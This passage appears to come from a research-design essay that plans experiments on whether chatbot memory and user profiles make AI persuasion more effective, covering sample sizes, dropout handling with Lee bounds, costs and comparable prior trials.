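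Yes-or-no actions have the disadvantage of containing less information than a 100-point opinion scale. If 10% of people sign a petition after generic persuasion and 15% after tailored persuasion, researchers need about 680 people per group to detect the difference. They need only about 140 people per group to detect a five-point gain on the opinion scale, if the residual standard deviation is 15 points.

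### Keeping people in the study

Dropout in similar studies has been manageable. Akbulut and colleagues lost 9.75% of participants over five days, and 9% of the people who started Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial did not reach the final session. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 15.7% of people assigned to a chatbot did not complete 12 sessions over three weeks.

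With 15% dropout, 15 groups of 300 would require recruiting about 5,300 people. Akbulut and colleagues paid $20 an hour for sessions that averaged 26 minutes. At that rate, eight sessions would cost about $69 per person, or roughly $370,000 for the full design. Comparing only the own-history and no-profile groups, with eight conversations and feedback, would cost about $50,000.

Unequal dropout is a bigger threat than dropout itself. If tailored arguments irritate people who disagree, and those people leave, the arguments will look more persuasive than they are. If 90% of the generic group finish but only 85% of the tailored group do, a method called Lee bounds can estimate the highest and lowest plausible gains. It removes the surplus participants from the generic group, taking those with the highest results in one calculation and those with the lowest in another. With a residual standard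 deviation of 15 points, this would move the estimate by about 1.8 points in either direction. That much uncertainty is tolerable when looking for a gain of 5 points, but it would make a gain of half a point impossible to establish.

### The closest existing trials

Kirk and colleagues came closest to this design in a preregistered trial between April and June 2025. About 2,000 British adults talked to a chatbot for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly varied whether the chatbot had memory and whether it discussed emotional topics or British policy. In the policy conversations, the chatbot always argued for a proposal, and participants rated their support before and after.

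People clearly noticed the chatbot's memory, but it mostly made no difference to the main outcomes: how much they liked the chatbot, their attachment to it, their wellbeing and their beliefs about AI. The ratings of policy support could also show whether memory made the arguments more persuasive. Roughly 500 people discussed policy with memory and 500 without, for up to 20 conversations each. With a residual of 15 points, the margin of error would be between 0.4 and 1.9 points, depending on how similar one person's conversations are to each other. Analyzing these ratings would be a much cheaper first step than a new trial, but it couldn't replace one, because participants chose a topic from a menu each time and the chatbot could draw only on its own conversations with them.

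Akbulut and colleagues compared no profile, a survey profile and memory in the same trial, with 992 people in the final analysis. The survey took a median of 26 minutes and covered personality, life events and hobbies, so its profiles were much richer than those in most persuasion experiments. They planned for 380 people per group to detect differences of 0.30 SD, which would be 4.5 points if the residual SD is 15 points. Personalization had no detectable effect on how close people felt to the chatbot or on how many impossible suggestions they accepted from it. But the conversations were about relationships, and the chatbot wasn't trying to change anyone's mind about a policy.

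*Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes a six-month field experiment to test whether regular chatbot use shifts political attitudes, either by making people more moderate or by reflecting their own views back at them. The experiment would measure the effect of using a chatbot, not the added effect of a user profile.

### Who could run it

The UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford have already worked together on large persuasion experiments and on Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial. They or a similar partnership could run most of the design with histories donated by consenting participants.

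A university team could also let the model learn from each participant's own reactions, but not from those of millions of other users, because, as *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes, chatbot companies own much of that data. A null result from a university trial would therefore put an upper limit on how much a personal history adds in that setting, but would leave open whether a company could make better use of the same history.
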